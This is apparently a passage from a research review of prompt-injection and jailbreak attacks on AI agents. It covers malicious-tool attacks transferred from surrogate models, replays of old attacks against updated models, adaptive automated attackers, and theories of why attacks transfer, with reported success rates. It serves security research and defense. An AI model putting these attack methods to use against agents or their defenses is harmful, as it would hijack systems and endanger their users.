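*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on an agent's actions instead of its answers. The attacker offers the agent a malicious tool that looks useful, such as one for repairing garbled text, and plants a short string where the agent will encounter it. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool at the step where the string appears. In a second version, the tool is presented as a way to resolve contradictions, and the string is in its description.

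The attacker knows the general kind of task and the agent's other tools, but not the agent's model or the user's exact request. Zhou and colleagues prepared the attacks entirely offline on small open models and ran them unchanged on agents that used other models. The table gives the results for attacks prepared on Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over seven scenarios involving tools such as Wikipedia and Google Maps.

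| Model running the agent | Garbled-text version | Contradiction version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (the surrogate) | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 61.5% | 42.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-3-Max | 84.6% | 15.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the garbled-text version also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each rate in the table comes from 52 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is about 39% to 65%, or wider if runs in the same scenario tend to have the same outcome.

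The two versions did about equally well on the surrogate but very differently on the larger models. On Qwen-3-Max, one worked more often than it had on the surrogate, and the other nearly stopped working. As with the copies of coding assistants, no single correction factor would predict success on the target from success on the surrogate.

These results seem to conflict with *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, in which text optimized on a small Qwen model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, but the attackers had different powers. Zhou and colleagues' attacker supplies one of the agent's tools, writes its description, and only needs the agent to choose that tool. An attacker who can only place text in a web page or email has a harder job.

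An inaccurate harness could defeat the attack even when the model was right. In one Wikipedia scenario, the researchers practiced on an agent with three tools and attacked agents running the same model with more:

| Tools in the target agent | Practiced with three tools | Practiced with the right number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 66.7% |

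Each figure comes from only six runs, so the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as 46%. The steady decline still suggests that the number of tools is part of the simulation gap.

Calling the malicious tool also does not always cause harm. It usually did in follow-up tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, because the harness ran the chosen tool automatically. The experiments used a research harness and assumed that the malicious tool was already available. A company that allows only approved tools, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, would block the attack before the model could choose the malicious tool.

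### Open and closed targets

Both *JailBound* and the study of AI judges found that attacks had lower average success on closed models than on open ones. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the groups overlap. In *JailBound*, Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, was more vulnerable than 19 of the 36 open models.

The cause is much less certain. Commercial services may filter requests and answers, and their models are often larger and have had more safety training. Wu and colleagues list these possibilities but say their experiments do not separate them. An outsider often can't tell whether a commercial service's refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

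A model's own training can evidently stop many transferred attacks, so filters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where the organizers had asked vendors to switch off their filters, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Meade and colleagues found that transferred text had no effect on some open models, which had no commercial filter.

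In the agent tests, the usual gap did not appear for the garbled-text attack. It succeeded 69% of the time on average against the three closed models in the table and 62% against the three open models other than the surrogate, possibly because filters built for chat check for dangerous requests and answers, and a call to a text-repair tool looks harmless. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require running the same attacks on the same model with its filters on and off, which only the vendor can arrange for most closed models.

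## Old attacks replayed against updated models

A replica can become outdated when the vendor replaces the deployed model, retrains it against known attacks or changes the software around it. Researchers measure the effect by replaying stored attacks against newer versions. Most old attacks do much worse, and some sets stop working almost entirely. Attackers who develop new attacks against the updated models still succeed, though less often than before.

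### Replays across model versions

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena's 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because participants had found some of the attacks on that model and none on Gemini 3 Pro. But the set contains at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again, the success rate of the rest would be

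(0.45 × 2,679 − 369) / (2,679 − 369) ≈ 36%

which is still more than twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacks in the set now almost always fail against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Arena's attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Wallace and colleagues replayed the Arena's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 and recorded one success, which turned out to be a grading error. They treat these attacks as held out of the model's training, although the Arena's organizers had shared with OpenAI attacks on its own models and on open models.

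GPT-Red's attacks show the same trend in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from its training run and replayed them on GPT models outside that run, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. An attacker who practices on a current model may therefore do better against a company that still runs an old one. Success rates measured on an old model will tend to overstate how well the attacks work on a new one.

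A whole class of attack can also lose most of its effect. Wallace and colleagues report that direct injections imitating the target's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the drop reflects a deliberate fix. The benchmark used newly generated attacks of this kind, which makes the drop more impressive than the failure of a fixed payload.

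Other old attacks still worked after the update. OpenAI sorted one collection of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on kinds of task left out of training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test.

An update can also create a weakness. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. An attacker practicing on a replica of an older model would have underestimated how well those planted instructions worked.

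A new harness can stop most old attacks without any change to the model. Damianakis and Psounis collected injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, then replayed one per scenario against the same model with a protective system added around it. They tested three such systems. In the 351 scenarios that all three could handle, 7.7% of the injections still worked with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The systems also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Damianakis and Psounis call the attack rates a lower bound because they did not adapt the injections to the new defenses.

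### Defenses that stopped only the old attacks

New attacks may be easy to find even when old ones fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, each with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks developed against that particular defense. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

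Some of the defenses simply added to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but an automated search that revised its attacks after each result succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

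Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injections, and its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate in the same setting. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognize that set without becoming resistant to others.

People were even better at finding new attacks. More than 500 joined a contest against the defenses. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together beat every scenario, the automated search beat 69%, and the fixed attacks beat none.

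These results show that working attacks existed, but not that they were easy to find. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and when attacking filters they gave the search the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. Their targets were research defenses and models from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since trained models against much stronger automated attackers.

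### Adaptive attacks on newer models

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are the best evidence that such training makes new attacks harder to find. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red query each model from GPT-5.3 onward and revise its attacks in their replica of the Arena. The success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The replica had no safeguards outside the model, which probably inflated that rate.

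That figure is an average over attempts, and an attacker who keeps trying can have a higher overall chance of success. In the July 2026 tests that Schneier on Security quoted, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with a rate below 4% per attempt.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, the same attacker that helped train it. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, and a more capable one probably would. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of attacker capability by using successive Gemini models as attackers. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, 16 copies of the attacking model shared notes while searching for an injection that worked. They could make up to 320 queries in total, and the target had no external defenses.

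The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 queries, or within the full budget in the last column.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
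| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until an equally capable model attacked it. With 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the 34% figure is about 25% to 44%.

The attack goals in this experiment were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes danger. A model might resist a request to steal data more often than these harmless requests, so the percentages do not estimate how often serious attacks would succeed.

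Some adaptive attackers have little success against recent models. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios, even though one could make up to 601 attempts per scenario. All four used fairly small open models to write the attacks. Given the Gemini results, a stronger attacking model might have succeeded in more scenarios.

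A search for attacks can also fail because the attacker neglected a technique that would have worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not explore it thoroughly.

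### Training on repetitive attacks

Vendors often retrain models on the attacks that their automated tools find. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of these attacks is not always better. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on.

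| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the other copy. Both kinds of retraining probably helped, though, because simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 test tasks against the original, unprotected model.

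The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it in new words. The model is then retrained on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about other attacks.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Both collections gained little variety after the early part of the tools' training, so the smaller one was repetitive too, and some other difference between the tools may have affected the results. The test was also small, and if the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

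Damianakis and Psounis cite another study that made a more direct comparison. It added automatically generated attacks, which clustered around two templates, to a model's training. This apparently made the model somewhat more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Attackers trained by reward can easily become repetitive, as happened in OpenAI's early runs with a single defender. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), hypothetical framing accounted for 14.4% of an automated attacker's successes in the first three rounds of training and 63.2% in the latest three.

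The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team built PIPETTE, which gives an attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

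### How long a rehearsed attack stays useful

A payload can stop working within days if the vendor learns of it. OpenAI fixed the attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A payload the vendor doesn't know about may work until the next model is released. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors in training every production model from GPT-5.3 onward, over about six months. Counting GPT-5.6, that is four models, or roughly one every six to eight weeks. An attack finished at a random point between releases would have three or four weeks on average before a new model appeared. It could last longer if it also worked on the new model or if the target's operator kept the old one.

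The replays are weaker evidence about attacks that remain secret, because vendors had seen many of the attacks in these tests and OpenAI had generated some of them itself. General improvements can stop attacks that a vendor has not studied. The fall from 45% to 16% between the two Gemini models may be an example, since the Arena's organizers ran that test before publishing their results. But no study has followed a set of undisclosed attacks through successive updates to a live product.

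An attacker's accumulated knowledge can lose value too. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a store of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, then set them against Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 queries per scenario. They compared this with starting from nothing, and with starting from nothing but saving each new strategy that worked:

| Attacker | Old strategies | No strategies | New strategies saved along the way |
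|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 65% | 95% |

The old strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one. Experience with the current target helped both much more. An attacker without query access could not gain that experience and might not notice that an old attack had stopped working.

A fixed attack usually succeeds less often as vendors update their models, while a model's measured robustness can fall as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.1, for example, looked far less robust against GPT-Red than against human attackers. Because published success rates can become outdated in either direction, they need to be reported with the model and harness versions, the attacker, the number of attempts and the date.

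Fixed attacks are easy to rerun on a new model, but adaptive attackers often are not, because many developers keep them private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one public adaptive attacker they could reproduce, from Meta's Prompt Siren toolkit. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defenses on. A version of their own attacker, limited to 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6. Damianakis and Psounis have released the code for AutoPI, so other researchers can repeat its adaptive tests on new models.

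## Explanations of why attacks transfer

An attack can work on two models even if different companies trained them on different data. Researchers have attributed this to fragile patterns that many models learn, to how closely the two models' sensitivities match, and to similarities in how models represent text internally. Experiments support each explanation, but most used image classifiers and chat models rather than agents. Work in computer vision and robotics also suggests that practice under varied conditions can prepare an attack or a skill for the real world better than practice in an exact replica.

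### Shared features

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013 that adversarial images made for one classifier often fool other classifiers, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). This suggested a common cause, because a random quirk of one network's training should not reappear in another.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that attacks transfer because neural networks behave largely linearly. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so tiny changes to many pixels can together produce a wrong answer. Classifiers that learn the same task tend to arrive at similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two simple classifiers trained on different images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They ended up with similar weights, so they would have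 similar adversarial images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a classifier can compute from an image x. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

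E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature, while a faint texture that people can't see might be a non-robust one. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favor ears over textures. If different classifiers learn the same non-robust textures from similar data, an attack that alters those textures will work on all of them.

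To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that a standard classifier put it in a wrong class, then labeled it with that class. A person might see a dog labeled "cat". The researchers trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, but the new classifiers were right 43.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The small alterations therefore contained real information about the classes.

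They also trained five network designs on the altered images. Adversarial images made against the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered images. Five designs are a small sample, but the shared-feature theory predicts this pattern and a theory of random quirks does not.

Shared features do not account for every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that did not exploit such features. These images did not transfer, and a classifier could not learn from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such attacks "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one model. These blind spots may explain why many attacks that GPT-Red tailored to one of nine defenders failed on the others.

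### Gradient alignment

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much damage an attack computed on a surrogate should do to a target. They used each classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows which small changes to the input would raise the loss fastest.

Call the surrogate's gradient g and the target's gradient h. The most damaging small change to the surrogate's input follows g. If the change has size ε, its effect on the target is

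increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × |h| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients:

cos θ = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

The cosine is 1 if both models are sensitive to the same changes in the same proportions, and 0 if their sensitivities are unrelated. A direct attack of the same size, made with full access to the target, could raise the target's loss by ε × |h|. The cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves, so at a cosine of 0.4 it raises the loss 40% as much.

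The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. The length of the target's gradient, |h|, measures the target's vulnerability, and the cosine measures how well that gradient aligns with the surrogate's. The third factor is the surrogate's complexity. A complex model can fit its training examples so closely that training it on other examples would give it a quite different loss function. An attack may then exploit a weak spot that exists only in the surrogate.

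They tested these ideas on classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate training images for surrogates and targets. Transferred attacks came closer to matching the success of direct attacks when the gradients were better aligned. Simpler surrogates produced more transferable attacks on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the available images. The main findings also held for software that detects malicious Android apps. But for attacks that tamper with a model's training data, the best surrogate was generally about as complex as the target.

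The advice to use simple surrogates applies less widely than the formula. Mao and colleagues found that surrogates of moderate depth could do better against commercial vision services.

The formula assumes that the loss changes roughly linearly with the input, which is reasonable only for small changes. Text changes by whole words rather than by the tiny amounts possible in an image, and a paragraph added to an email is a large change. Computing the cosine also requires access to the target's internals, which outsiders usually lack. For prompt injection, the formula is therefore more useful for distinguishing between two explanations of transfer, a weak target and a well-matched surrogate, than for predicting a success rate.

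### Similar internal representations

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called representations, and revises them layer by layer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and scored ten responses to each prompt.

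They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped. The more the lists overlapped, the better a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Prediction was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong prediction.

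This result concerns the ranking of attacks, not the transfer rate. A target could resist nearly every attack, and the few that succeeded could still be exactly the ones ranked highest by the source model's scores.

Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly, by training each of three models to imitate a model from another family, using only that model's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the imitated one. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity causes transfer. However, imitation may have changed more than the representations, and transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

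*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses stored responses from models already tested to predict how susceptible an untested model will be to jailbreaks.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. They computed 10,000 nonsense endings for harmful requests on each of four small models. Endings that pushed the representation further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests they were not made for. Similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference to whether an ending made for one worked on the other.

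Most of that evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Endings made on Llama, the more robust of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's endings did on Llama, where too few worked to analyze. For the endings made on Llama, the size of the push away from refusal helped predict which ones worked on Qwen. When the researchers built endings to produce a larger push, the success rate on Llama rose only from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, so the push is far from a complete explanation.

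### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why attacks on text often transfer when attack images usually fail. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input, but one stores its internal numbers in a rotated form. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, because the models' answers never differ. A change made directly to one model's internal numbers will usually point in the wrong direction in the other. If the rotation is random and the representation has H dimensions, the average size of the effect that remains is about

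√(2 / (πH))

of the original. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they were not made for, while attacks that changed the internal layers mostly failed on those classifiers.

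In many models that accept both text and images, an adapter converts each image into numbers that the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues found that different models' adapters produced very different numbers from the same images. They argue that an attack image therefore behaves like a change to the model's internals, which would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' attack images rarely transferred. Text attacks on the same kind of model transferred with success rates ranging from 0% to 100% across targets.

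Internal attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in later training. The few successes that Schaeffer and colleagues had with images also involved near-identical models.

"Similar representations" means different things in the two papers. The overlap score that Angell and colleagues used is unaffected by rotation, which suits attacks that enter as text. An attack on internals needs the numbers themselves to match. One of the scores that Gupta and colleagues tried reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models, yet internal attacks almost always failed to transfer between them. A similarity score is therefore useful only if it suits the way the attack enters the model.

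### Identical training, different weaknesses

If models share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, two models trained on the same data should fail on nearly the same attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models. They ran pretraining, the long first stage of training, three separate times on each of 25 collections of text. They then made two versions of each resulting model by applying the same safety training in two random orders.

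The researchers tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model. For each pair of models, they correlated the prompts' success rates and corrected for the randomness of individual responses. The last column of the table takes the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model and gives the share that were as reliable on the other.

| What the two models shared | Correlation between success rates | Reliable prompts that stayed reliable |
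|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Training models on the same data did little to help attacks transfer between them unless the models also came from the same training run. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Repeating a run with the same starting point and data order raised the correlation only to 0.844, because small differences in how the hardware did the calculations still produced a different model.

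These results count against a strict version of the shared-data theory, but the models also had a lot in common. The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data is high partly because some templates are strong, and some requests easy, on almost any model. When Chang and colleagues removed those general effects from one group of prompts, the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. General techniques therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, while whether a particular technique works on a particular request depends much more on the individual run. The 25 collections may also have shared many patterns, since all were text for training general language models.

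The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, and the tests used jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but on a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, pairs from the same run still agreed more than pairs from separate runs.

### Adversarial images in the physical world

Computer vision researchers faced an early version of the simulation gap when they tested adversarial images outside the computer. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Many still fooled it, but some stopped working after being printed and photographed.

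In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that adversarial examples threatened self-driving cars, because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. In their tests, a network classified most pictures of an altered sign correctly, and they suggested that such an attack works only within a small range of distances.

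*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018) showed that an attacker can prepare for this variation. The researchers designed stickers for a stop sign using images of the sign under many conditions. The stickers fooled the target classifier in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier only had to name a sign already cropped from the frame, so the result doesn't show that a car's full system would have misread it. It does show that an attack that works only under exact conditions can be a poor guide to what a better-prepared one can do.

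### Varied practice

Robotics researchers vary their simulations to train skills that work in the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues used only simulated pictures to train a network to locate objects. They varied the textures, lighting and camera position at random, rather than trying to make the pictures realistic, so that the real world would look like one more variation to the network. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, accurately enough for a robot to pick them up.

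GPT-Red's training resembles domain randomization in some ways. GPT-Red practiced on many defenders and later found attacks through an unfamiliar harness. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became better against that defender but worse against others.

But GPT-Red learned to query each target and adapt to its weaknesses, whereas Tobin's network applies one fixed skill everywhere. Varied practice is therefore a much better explanation of why GPT-Red's skill transfers than of why its payloads do.

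The published results also do not show that variety in training mattered more than the accuracy of the simulation. Wallace and colleagues do not report a comparison that changed only the amount of variety and measured success on a live agent. In the vending machine test, GPT-Red had both varied training and a close simulation of the target, so its success could be due as much to the simulation's accuracy as to the variety.

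Other evidence on whether varied practice improves transfer is mixed. In Nyberg and colleagues' network defense experiments, agents that had practiced with random false alarms coped better with imitation employees. But Gupta and colleagues found that computing an attack on up to seven image classifiers at once did not improve transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw no benefit from using eight models. In Zhou and colleagues' small test of malicious tools, attacks worked better when the practice agent had the same number of tools as the target, but they did not test practice with a varying number.

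### Robust sources, model families and harnesses

The explanations imply different patterns in the earlier experiments. Most of the entries below are inferences from the theories that the researchers did not test on agents.

| Explanation | Attacks found on robust models | Models from the same family | Changes to the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | No clear prediction | More transfer if the training data are similar | No clear prediction |
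| Gradient factors | Work better on more vulnerable targets, as attacks from any source do | More transfer if the gradients align | Some effect, because gradients depend on the whole input |
| Similar representations | More transfer, if only strong attacks beat robust models | More transfer, especially from a shared pretraining run | Some effect, because context changes the model's internal state |
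| Varied practice | Practice on a range of models beats practice on one robust model | Practice should include several families | Practice on several harnesses should help with a new one |

Attacks found on robust models transfer better than attacks found on weak ones, and the simplest explanation is the target's own vulnerability. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew unsafe responses from the tiny OPT-125m. Because OPT-125m has no safety training to overcome, the jailbreak's success on that model is no evidence that the two models share a weakness.

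Whether two models belonged to the same family affected how well attacks transferred between them in the 2025 competition, but hardly at all in *JailBound*. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because models in the same family can share much of their training data but come from separate pretraining runs, as models of different sizes often do. A shared pretraining run may predict shared weaknesses better than family membership does.

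Similar representations offer the clearest explanation of why the harness affects obedience. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests that kept the attack the same and changed only surrounding context unrelated to safety. Success rates differed between contexts, and so did the model's internal state just before it answered. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a simple classifier could use this state to tell which was which about 97% of the time. The paper does not claim that the internal state caused the outcome. A similar shift could explain why moving the tool descriptions changed the success rate in Jia and colleagues' banking test, but they did not measure one.

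These theories of models explain only whether a model obeys, not failures caused by permissions or triggers, such as when GitHub does not run a workflow for an outsider or network rules stop stolen data from leaving. In the earlier invented example with a live success rate of 6%, even an attack that the model always obeyed would succeed only 15% of the time (0.5 × 1 × 0.3) because of the mail filter and the blocked actions.

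## How much an attacker needs to know about the target

An attacker needs information about the target to build an accurate replica, but one who can freely try inputs on the target hardly needs a replica. In experiments, attackers succeed much more often when they can see how the target responds. Most studies give attackers more information than an outsider would have. The injections that security companies have found on the open web show few signs of being prepared for a particular agent.

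### The value of query access

In OpenAI's replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Wallace and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-5.5 write one attack for each scenario without access to the target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to test and revise attacks this way, did better still.

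The gap that Wallace and colleagues found between GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers' 13% combines the effects of skill, number of tries and feedback. More tries alone could account for much of it. If one attack works 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 13 independent attacks works is

1 − 0.87¹³ ≈ 84%

Attacks on a hard scenario tend to fail together, so 13 would usually not be enough. But the calculation shows that a large gap can arise without any difference in skill.

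The Arena's human participants had query access too, since they saw each agent's response and could try again. Dziemian and colleagues report that, as a group, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model, so they must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least that share of the scenarios it faced. The 13% figure for humans is therefore probably an average over individual attacks, and it understates what a group of people can achieve. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

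Other comparisons in the GPT-Red paper hold some of the factors fixed:

| Comparison | Skill | Number of tries | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and human attackers | Different | Different | Different | 84% against 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5 with and without query access | Same | Different | Different | Much better with access |
| One model making successive or independent tries | Same | Same | Different | Better when it saw each result |
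| GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with equal numbers of queries | Different | Same | Same | GPT-Red better |

One experiment tested whether an attacker does better when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. An internal OpenAI model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, either in independent attempts or in successive ones, where it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of queries, it succeeded on more problems when it had feedback, and the advantage was greatest when it made many queries.

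Comparing GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of queries isolates the effect of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red tended to make more queries when it was free to choose, so without this control its results would reflect both better attacks and more queries. Because the experiments used different attackers and tasks, they can't show how much of the 71-point gap between GPT-Red and humans came from skill, the number of tries or feedback.

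Feedback becomes more valuable as an attacker makes more queries. For comparison, someone who has 14 guesses at a number from 1 to 10,000, with no feedback, will find it 0.14% of the time. If they are told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, 14 guesses are always enough, because each can halve the remaining range. An agent's responses are much less informative, but they still help an attacker decide which approaches to abandon.

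The Arena's participants used the agents' responses to choose which attempts to submit for judging. An attacker who could not see the responses would have had to choose without that information. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. Counting the unsubmitted attempts as failures lowers the success rate to 3.2%.

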